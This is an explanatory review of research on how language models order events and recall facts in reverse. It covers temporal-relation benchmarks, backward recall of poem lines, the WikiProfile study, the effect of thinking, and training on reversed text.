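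### Events described in a text

Stories often mention a later event first. A story may describe a job interview and only then mention that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July". In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues tested whether models can work out the order of events in such stories. They wrote 360 English narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and asked five models how every event in a story relates in time to every other.

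The possible answers were the 13 relations that James Allen defined in 1983 for events with a start and an end. "Before" means the first event ends before the second starts. "Meets" means the first ends exactly when the second starts. Four more are "overlaps", "starts", "during" and "finishes". Each of these six relations has a separate converse, and the last relation, "equals", is its own converse. Exactly one of the 13 holds between any two events.

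Each model received a story with a list of its events and filled in a table with a row and a column for every event. Each pair of events therefore came up twice, once in each order, and the second answer should have been the converse of the first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke this rule in 0.3% of the pairs for which it gave both answers. The rate was 6.4% for GPT-6-Luna, 21.3% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable tables.

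DeepSeek can evidently turn "before" into "after". It may have done so without rereading the story, because its first answer was already in its output when it wrote the second. Consistency did not make its answers correct, since DeepSeek was wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered. Sakhawat and colleagues also used a solver to make each model's answers consistent while changing as few as possible. This changed accuracy on the answered pairs by at most 2.5 percentage points, so missing converses were not the main source of error.

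The order of telling seemed to matter more. The table below covers pairs in which one event happened before the other.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier event told first | Accuracy, later event told first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% |

All these figures are low, largely because they count missing answers as wrong. The models often wrote a row with one symbol too many or too few, and the scoring program discarded the whole row. On the pairs they answered, across all 13 relations, DeepSeek was right about 75% of the time and GPT-6-Luna about 73%. Gemini and Qwen would have done better by always answering "before". The models were inexpensive (the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars), so stronger ones might do better.

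The difference between the two columns is hard to interpret because the list of events usually followed the order of the story. The scored question is how the first event on the list relates to the second, so "after" is correct exactly when the list puts the later event first. For example, the correct answer is "after" if the list gives the interview first and the earlier shortlisting second, and "before" if the order is reversed. A model could fail on the "after" pairs because it follows the order of the story, assumes that the list is chronological, or favors the answer "before".

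In one statistical analysis, Sakhawat and colleagues controlled for the correct answer and found no significant effect of the order in which the story told the events. But for these pairs, controlling for the correct answer also removes any effect of the list. They therefore grouped the answered pairs by whether the story, the list, both or neither put the later event first, and compared the groups. The story and the list disagreed for only about 7% of all pairs, but that still left about 4,000 of DeepSeek's answers to compare.

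DeepSeek was right 91–92% of the time unless both the story and the list put the later event first, when its accuracy fell to 74%. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, falling to 71%. Neither model had a general difficulty with "after", because both did well when only the list put the later event first and "after" was the correct answer. Gemini scored 38% or 23%, depending on the story, whenever the list put the later event first. Sakhawat and colleagues suspect that it relied on the list, although a preference for "before" would produce the same result.

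It is reasonable to rely somewhat on the order in which a story tells events. People also tend to assume that successive clauses describe successive events unless a word or tense indicates otherwise. The study did not measure how well people do on these stories, which limits how far we can compare models with people.

### When the wording runs against the order of events

A single sentence can also mention the later event first. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 38 models a series of pictures and had them judge statements about two of the events. If A comes before B in the pictures, "A before B" and "A. Then, B" mention the events in the order they happen. "B after A" and "B. Earlier, A" are equally true but mention them in reverse. The relations were easier for the models when the wording followed the order of events.

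Even so, InternVL2.5, with 26 billion weights, judged only 57% of the two-event statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy rose only to 58% on the statements for which it had matched both events to the right pictures. The main difficulty was therefore relating the events to each other, rather than recognising them.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) used invented events and no pictures, so models could rely only on the wording. "Wugfest happened even before Daxday took place" and "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" both imply that Wugfest started first. The study tested 17 models with up to 14 billion weights on 24 such connecting words and phrases, asking which event started first. Models generally did better than chance, but their accuracy varied widely.

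A model could score 92.5% on connectives like "before" and "then" by always naming the event mentioned first, because these words normally introduce the later event. The same shortcut scores only 56.4% on connectives like "after" and "once", because they can also open the sentence, as in "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened". A model that did well on "before" and badly on "after" might therefore understand neither. Brubaker and colleagues could not tell whether their models used this shortcut. The most consistent results came from the larger chat models and from a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to think before answering.

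How often a connective appeared in a large collection of web text did not predict how well models handled it. This is weak evidence against rarity as the cause of models' errors with connectives, because the count could not separate the different meanings of words like "since".

### Events known from training

In all these tests, the prompt contained the information the model needed. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, instead asked about real events that models had to know from training. They collected major events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia, then asked each model to date individual events and to say whether event A happened before event B.

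| Model | Correct year | Correct order, same year | Correct order, 100 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 53.5% | 86.6% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 52.8% | 70.4% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.9% | 48.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |

The gap between dating events and ordering them is clearest in Jamba. It gave the right year for three-quarters of events, so it should date both events correctly in about 57% of pairs. If it compared those years and guessed on the remaining pairs, it would be right about 78% of the time. But it did no better than chance on events a century apart. GPT-4 did somewhat better than the same calculation predicts, so it may well have used the dates to order events.

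Wallat and colleagues report the same score for Qwen, 81.1%, at distances of 1, 10 and 100 years but 57.5% at 5 years, which may be an error in the published table. They describe only questions with "before", so the scores can't show whether a model contradicts itself.

Allen-Zhu and Li offer a likely explanation for the gap. In their experiments with invented biographies, they also trained models to compare facts about two people, such as whose university ranked higher. With 100 possible ranks, accuracy was barely above chance even after 2.5 million practice examples. Models did much better when they wrote out the two facts before comparing them. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately may have learned both dates and still be unable to compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li note that people can do such simple comparisons in their heads.

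More recent results fit this explanation. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models to put events they had learned about in training in chronological order. As the lists grew longer, most models still got the order roughly right but produced far fewer perfect lists. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any length with reasoning effort set to medium or high, but at lower settings it also did worse on longer lists. If the model lacked the converse of "before", more reasoning about the same facts would be unlikely to remove every error.

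Wallat and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to reversing a fact, asking questions such as "Who was the American president in 2005?" and then the inverse, "When was Bush the American president?" GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the first kind correctly, but got both versions right only 16.5% of the time. The other five models lost between 55% and 68% of their correct answers when both versions had to be right. Wallat and colleagues conclude that many of the correct answers did not come from a sound grasp of the fact. But the second question asks for a whole period instead of a single name, which makes it harder regardless of direction.

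### The line before

A model can't use dates to work out the order of lines in a poem, speech or anthem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Function*, asked GPT-4 for the next line (a forward question) and the previous line (a reverse question) in 20 poems. It gave the next line correctly for 19 poems (95%) and the previous line for one (5%). The test was tiny, but Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar gap with *Pride and Prejudice*, where GPT-4 produced the next sentence in 65.9% of cases and the preceding sentence in 0.8%.

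Quotation may also play a part with famous texts, since people quote some lines far more often than others. *Beyond Memorization* (2024) avoids this problem by having a GPT-2 model memorise a set of passages. It reports exact-match accuracy for the sentences just after and just before a given one, under three conditions.

| Condition | Next sentence | Previous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 96.0% | 79.0% |
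| Passage in the weights, with only its label in the prompt | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Passage in the weights, recited before answering | 85.0% | 81.0% |

The model could produce the previous sentence after reciting the whole passage, so it had stored that sentence. Reciting copies the text from the weights into the prompt. Most of the failure therefore comes from the model's inability to retrieve the earlier sentence directly.

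A smaller gap remains even when the passage is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in small transformers trained on sequences of numbers. The models learned to find the number after a given one more easily than the number before it.

Given only a passage's label, the same GPT-2 model could recite the first sentence 97.5% of the time, the second 5% of the time, and the last never. This is a forward task, so recall depends on having the right starting point as well as on direction.

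### How a repeated phrase can lead back

The best-known example of the problem uses the United States national anthem. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But when asked the reverse question, which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it repeatedly gave a different line from the anthem. Llama-3-405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed, even when prompted to reason step by step.

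In principle, a model that only predicts forwards has enough information to find the earlier line. By Bayes' rule, the most probable previous line is the candidate s with the highest value of

P(given line | s) × P(s)

The first factor is the probability that the given line follows s, and the second is the probability of s itself. A model can calculate both for any suggested line. Finding s is difficult because there are too many possible lines to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ lines of ten tokens. A multiple-choice question avoids this difficulty by listing the candidates.

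Nwadike and colleagues argue that ordinary text sometimes provides a way to find candidates. They call a word or phrase a cycle token if it recurs and so connects a later part of a text to an earlier part. They demonstrated the idea with a two-layer transformer trained on short sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Here 155 comes before 264, and the model has to get from 264 back to 155:

1. Given 264, the model predicts 79, because 79 followed 264 in training.
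2. Given 79, it predicts 155, because 155 followed the first 79 in training.

The model has reached the earlier number using only forward predictions. Without the second 79, it would not have learned what to predict after 264. In this experiment, the small transformer learned to complete every step with 100% accuracy, and the method still worked when other numbers separated 264 from the final 79.

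The method fails if several different numbers follow 79 in training, because the model can't identify the right one. With four equally common continuations, it picked correctly a quarter of the time. The method also fails if the model has already learned another continuation for the exact pair 264, 79, because it then produces that continuation and never gets back to 155.

In real text, a title can act as a cycle token. "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article about the anthem, next to many different parts of its text and history. A model that starts from a late line may reach this phrase and then continue with words that came before that line. But because the phrase has so many continuations, the model will often need to produce several candidates before it finds the right line.

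Nwadike and colleagues therefore split the question into two prompts. They first ask the model for the lines surrounding the given line, or for everything it knows about that line, and then ask it to pick out the previous line from what it has just written. This worked with both GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B for all of their well-known texts, about 50 speeches, poems and nursery rhymes.

The result shows that these models had stored the previous lines in their weights, but it is weaker evidence that they retrieved them through cycle tokens. A model could also recognise the anthem, recite the verse from its first line and stop at the right place, as GPT-2 did with its memorised passages. The title would then identify the text, and the model would not need a repeated phrase in the middle to reach the earlier lines. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that linking a large model's recall to particular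 phrases in its training text would take further work on the model's internals.

Numbering can serve the same purpose. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could use verse numbers to find the preceding verse of the Bible. It can identify the number of the given verse, subtract one and recite the verse with that number, so the only thing it has to recall backward is the number that comes before the given verse. For this reason, they suggest adding line numbers to training documents. Most novels and poems have no line or verse numbers in the text that models read.

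These results all come from models released by the end of 2024, and a current model that thinks before answering could carry out the two-step recall unprompted. *GhazalBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of memorised Persian ghazals and Shakespeare's sonnets, doesn't settle whether it would, because it tests recall of the second verse from the first. The 5% for GPT-4 is best read as a measurement of one early model answering directly.

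### Backward recall in people

People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues mention this parallel but say it is unclear how the human effect relates to the reversal curse. Someone who wants to know which letter comes before Q may silently run through the alphabet from L or M. This resembles the two-step recall in language models, except that the person doesn't need to write the letters down.

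The parallel is weaker for other kinds of facts. Experiments on backward recall typically ask people to repeat a short list they have just seen or heard, which is closer to reading from a prompt than to recalling something learned long ago. A person who can't recite a poem backwards may still easily name the composer of a piece of music after learning the fact in the other order.

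## Do the strongest current models still fail in reverse?

Leading models still do worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when they answer immediately, though they now get most reverse questions right. The gap nearly closes when they reason before answering. The main evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. The newest models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025.

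### A test built from Wikipedia

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A forward question asks who the bassist was. A reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

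Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. Each fact has two forward and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased as a person might ask it. All four also have a multiple-choice version. Two other tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact. They give the model the article's text up to the point where the target appears, then have it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The encoding tasks always ran without thinking, so the model could not work out the target from other facts.

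Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. The table shows six of the 13 models. A fact counts as known only if the model usually answers all four open questions correctly.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
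| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

The best models had encoded nearly all the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. Size helped more with encoding than with recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without thinking rose from 13% in the smallest model to 40% in the two largest. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5 in every column.

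### How large is the gap?

With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse ones. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. The gap is far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, where reversal accuracy was near zero. It is also smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents.

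The comparison slightly favors forward questions, because a fact counts as encoded only if the model produces the target. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The same was true when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

Other features of the test make reverse questions easier. Each question must have a single right answer, so reverse questions often need an extra clue. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* was one of several films that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question asks which film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" premiered there. A model can identify the film from its director without using the festival.

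The facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere. WikiProfile takes the direction of a fact from one article, but a model has read much more. An obituary of a musician, for instance, would normally name the musician before the band. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. Some of GPT-5's correct answers therefore probably come from text that stated the fact in the other order, so its 74% doesn't measure how often it can reverse a fact it learned in only one order.

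The results for popular and obscure articles fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could immediately recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Popular facts appear in more texts, so they are more likely to appear in both orders. But the model also sees them more often overall, and comparing articles by page views can't separate the two effects.

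### A failure of recall or of storage?

Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have stored these facts but have trouble retrieving them, and in an August 2026 summary they call the reversal curse "a recall problem." Their main evidence is the multiple-choice test. They reason that a model with no link from Paterson to Love and Money should fail even when the band's name is among the choices. But reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in this format, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions.

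The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because a model with only a forward link could pass the test by checking each option, as the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. The options in the example are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can rule out Friends Again, since the question names it as the musicians' former band, then recall the bassist of each remaining band and choose the one whose bassist is Paterson. WikiProfile suits this strategy because the source is often the article's title, which is a good starting point for recalling what the article says.

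"Recall problem" is still a fair description in the sense that the weights contain the information needed to answer, and a larger model or more training data may not fix the problem. It is unclear whether the weights encode any direct association from Paterson to the band. One way to find out would be to test the model only on facts for which it fails the forward question. If it recognises the source by checking each option forwards, it should do poorly on these facts.

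The published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough look at how closely the two directions are connected. Without thinking, they imply the following split of its encoded facts:

| Open questions answered correctly | Share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| Both directions | about 65% |
| Forward only | about 18% |
| Reverse only | about 9% |
| Neither | about 8% |

If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, GPT-5 would answer both questions correctly for about 61% of the facts (0.829 × 0.74). The actual figure is only slightly higher. If the model stored each fact once, in a form it could use in both directions, the connection should be much stronger, with most facts available in both directions or in neither. But the two questions also give different clues, which weakens the connection too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

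Smaller models provide more direct evidence. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the representations in models that had learned to answer in both directions through masked training. The results were consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one for each direction, and showed little sign of a single representation that served both. Even a model that answers every reverse question correctly may therefore have learned each fact twice.

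### How thinking helps

Thinking raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by about 12 points on forward questions, to roughly 95%, and by about 19 points on reverse ones, to roughly 93%. This cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap also narrowed in most other models. The main exceptions were in the Gemma 3 family, whose models have no special training in thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

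A model that thinks could turn the reverse question about Paterson into a series of forward ones:

1. It lists bands that fit the clues, such as Scottish bands of the 1980s.
2. For each band, it recalls the members, in the same order as the training text.
3. It answers with the band whose bassist was Paterson.

This is the multiple-choice strategy, except that the model has to generate the options itself. It works only if the model lists the right band. That is easier with real facts, because the model can use a nationality, a genre or a decade to narrow the search. An invented celebrity has few such connections to anything else in the weights.

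Calderon and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which thinking helps the model retrieve a stored fact. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It also made their answers more consistently correct, so they were not just producing a wider variety of guesses. But the encoding tasks test the forward direction, and a model that checks candidates also needs the forward fact, so both accounts predict that thinking will help mainly with encoded facts.

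Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps even with simple factual questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can turn thinking on or off, and drew 100 answers to each question in each mode. The correct answer was more likely to appear among the 100 with thinking on, in some cases nearly twice as likely. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain did not come mainly from breaking a question into parts.

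Part of the gain from thinking came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Real thinking scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so the filler provided most of the benefit when the model had one attempt. But on a measure that gives more weight to large numbers of attempts, the filler never matched real thinking, and very long filler made results worse.

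The content of the thinking mattered as well. Gekhman and colleagues found that the models listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described how they would search for the answer, and seldom worked through a chain of deductions. When the researchers extracted the related facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off, it recovered most of the gain from thinking.

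For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king if it answered immediately. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers put the facts it had recalled in the prompt, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth.

Gekhman and colleagues did not separate forward questions from reverse ones, so their results don't show which mechanism closed GPT-5's gap. The listing of candidates makes the forward-checking strategy plausible, but meaningless filler also improves recall, so better reverse recall doesn't prove that the model uses that strategy. Replacing a model's thinking with filler on WikiProfile's reverse questions would help to show which mechanism is responsible. If the gap stayed closed, the model would not need to write down and check candidates.

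A model that recalls facts on the way to an answer may also recall false ones, and its answer is then more likely to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the first set of questions correctly when all the facts in its thinking were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. In a reverse question, misremembering a band's bassist could lead the model to reject the right band or accept the wrong one.

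Models may not yet make the best use of thinking for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four models trained to reason did not, by default, reason as well as they could on trivia questions, and that further training could help them recall what they had learned. Training can also make thinking less necessary. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made the model reliably give answers that it had rarely given before. This works only if the model gives the right answer at least occasionally, which would be hard for Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 because it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

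Reasoning still helps recall in at least one newer model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,094 questions that require more than one account for a complete answer. Turning on reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. The study doesn't compare forward and reverse questions, so it can't show whether the gap in GPT-5 has persisted. Repeating Calderon and colleagues' test would be fairly cheap, since they estimate that testing one leading model costs about $500.

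### Practice with a form of request

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026) shows that a model can learn a fact and still be unable to produce it on request. Jang, Kim and Lee trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, on the capitals of invented countries. They first trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions and instructions. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

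The table shows how often each copy gave the correct capital for the new facts. Neither copy was trained on these requests, apart from the first form.

| Request | Earlier practice with statements only | Earlier practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

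Both copies had learned the new facts, but how they could use them depended on their earlier practice. The first copy still scored zero on the second request after training four times as long on the new facts. Earlier practice helped even when it used the wrong capitals, which raised the score on that request to 64%, or currencies instead of capitals, which raised it to 90%. The last row shows that practice carried over much less to some forms than to others.

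Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the representation at the last position before the answer. Replacing it with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy on the second request from zero to 96%. A representation taken from a request about a different country worked almost as well, so the replacement put the model in a state from which it could retrieve the capital, rather than supplying the answer itself.

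This supports Calderon and colleagues' point that a wrong answer doesn't mean a fact is missing from the weights. But the experiment tested only the forward direction, from country to capital. Reverse questions seem to pose a further difficulty, because practice with a new wording can carry over to new facts, but practice with reverse questions did not in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

The larger models in Calderon and colleagues' study show a similar contrast. They were trained on questions in many forms, and switching between WikiProfile's two phrasings made no significant difference to any of them, but switching direction still did.

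## Is it because text states facts mostly in one order?

Articles about film stars sometimes mention their parents, but few texts start with the parents and then name the star. A model trained on such articles gets some practice at predicting "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", and little or none at predicting "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". If this imbalance causes the reversal curse, training on text that states facts in both orders should remove the curse.

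This explanation has two versions. In the first, a model can answer in a given direction only if its training text stated that particular fact in that direction. In the second, the model has seen too few facts in both orders to learn the general rule, and with more of them it would start to reverse new facts. To tell the two apart, researchers can train a model on many facts in both orders and one further fact in a single order, then ask the reverse question about that fact. If the model only lacked examples of the rule, it should succeed once it has seen enough of them.

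A larger training set may not be enough. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* points out that text mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Even a training set the size of the internet therefore contains many facts that appear only once, and so in only one order.

### A thousand celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs (28% according to a figure caption in the same paper). For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son.

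This result is suggestive at best, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. Selection also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent, which guaranteed a score of 100% in that direction. If the two questions were equally hard and success on one were independent of success on the other, GPT-4 would still fall from 100% to 79% on these pairs. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall to 33%.

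Since a parent may have several children, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once, which gave it a higher score than a single attempt would have. But OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score more when the question starts from a little-known parent. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Llama-1 models that had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

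Even so, the two questions differ in more than order, because one starts from a famous name and the other from a name the model has rarely seen.

### Counting names in the training text

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer publishes its training data, so the researchers could measure how rare a name was. They indexed 11 terabytes of this text and counted the mentions of each of a large set of people, places and other named things. About two-thirds had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000.

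They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about symmetric relations, such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?", and repeated each question with the names swapped. Swapping changes only the order of the names, since the relation word stays the same. The table shows how often the 32-billion-weight model answered yes when one name had at least 100,000 mentions and the other fewer than 1,000.

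| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twin town | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shares a border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. When both names were common, the gap disappeared for all four relations, and the scores for spouses were 66.6% and 67.3%.

He and colleagues suggest that famous names tend to be the subjects of sentences and therefore come first. This gets some support from Lin and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia, where most sentences containing a person's name had a name as their subject. But the study counted how often each name was mentioned, not which of the two names came first in a sentence. It also tested recognition, since both names were in the question. And because all the statements were true, a model that answers yes more readily after a famous name would produce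 the same results.

### What one training text contributes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took a different approach. An influence function estimates how the probability of a given answer would change if developers added one more text to the training data. In simplified form, the influence of a text z is

influence(z) ≈ ∇log P(answer | prompt)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

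The symbol ∇ stands for a list with one number per weight, which gives the effect of raising that weight slightly. The list on the right shows how training on z would change the weights, and the list on the left shows which changes would make the answer more probable. The matrix between them adjusts for how much each change would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training data. The influence is high when training on z would change the weights in ways that make the answer more probable.

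The researchers applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They first looked for the training texts that most influenced a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". These texts consistently mentioned the first president before the name, though their wording varied widely.

The researchers then wrote texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence, and what remained stayed the same when they deleted everything except the name. The reversed sentence had therefore made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar without linking it to the presidency. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiments, in which the correct name became no more probable than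 a random one.

The effect extends to translation. For translation from English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly gave the English before the Mandarin. Reversing that order generally cut the influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example, the influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, barely above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

If these estimates are right, how often text states a fact matters less than how often it does so in the order the question needs. However, an influence function approximates the effect of a very small change to a model that has finished training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes earlier in training, which their method could miss.

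### Adding the missing order

Experiments that change the training data test this explanation more directly. If a model fails because the description never comes before the name in its training text, adding text in that order should fix the failure.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by a team at Meta, supplies both orders automatically by training the model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. One version keeps names and titles intact, so "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time" might become "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". Another version cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses their order.

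The team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. The table shows its accuracy on reverse questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Learned name first, asked for the name | Learned description first, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Also reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Also reversed in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

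Accuracy on forward questions barely changed. Reversing the text while keeping only names intact did not help with descriptions, because the model practised producing the words of each description in the wrong order. In a simpler test with artificial five-word names, reversing the text word by word gave 2% accuracy, while reversing it with each name kept whole gave 100%.

Training on reversed text also helped with the invented biographies on which Allen-Zhu and Li's models had failed. A model could now produce a person's full name 99% of the time when given all six attributes, but it still scored zero when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict it only from the whole set.

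Results from pretraining were more modest. The Meta team trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name celebrities from their parents. With ten attempts per question, a model trained in the ordinary way on 2 trillion tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a model trained on half as much text in both directions. These small models also rarely managed to name a celebrity's parents. Accuracy at naming celebrities from their parents was still rising when training ended.

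Using every text twice doubles the computing needed to train on it. When both used the same amount of computing, the model with the best reverse accuracy averaged 47.6% on nine standard tests, while the ordinarily trained model averaged 49.4%. Finding the names in trillions of tokens also takes a lot of computing, so the team kept names intact in only 5% of the reversed text and reversed the rest word by word.

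### How much reversed text does a fact need?

Guo and colleagues had found that the order of the names mattered far more than the relation word. They used a second language model to split each training sentence about a celebrity's parent into meaningful pieces, such as names and phrases. They then trained the first model on sentences with the pieces in their original order, reversed, or shuffled at random. For the copy trained on "A's father is B", accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 6% to 95%. Reversing single tokens instead of pieces raised it only to 11%.

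The method rearranges sentences instead of adding new ones, so the amount of training stays the same. However, it requires an extra model to process every sentence beforehand, and the trained model is somewhat less accurate on forward questions.

Guo and colleagues also varied how often each order appeared. They used instructions that gave the answer before the question, like the ones Llama-1 had failed on, and tested LLaMA-7B on 100 of them.

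| Original order | Shuffled | Reversed | Forward questions correct | Reverse questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 91% | 80% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 90% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 81% | 89% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Reverse accuracy rises steeply once some of the training text has the missing order, then levels off, while forward accuracy falls as the original order becomes rarer. The fact-specific version of the data explanation predicts this. But rearranged sentences are not normal English, and shuffling sometimes puts the question first too, so we can't tell from the table how many ordinary reversed sentences a model needs to see for each fact.

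Zhu and colleagues used ordinary sentences and found nearly equal accuracy in both directions when training included both orders. But the facts they presented in both orders and those they presented in only one differed in more than order. The first were about people's jobs, where the model had to choose among 300 real occupations. The second were about family members and friends, where it had to choose among up to a million invented names. The study also did not vary how often each order appeared.

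### Reversals written by a model

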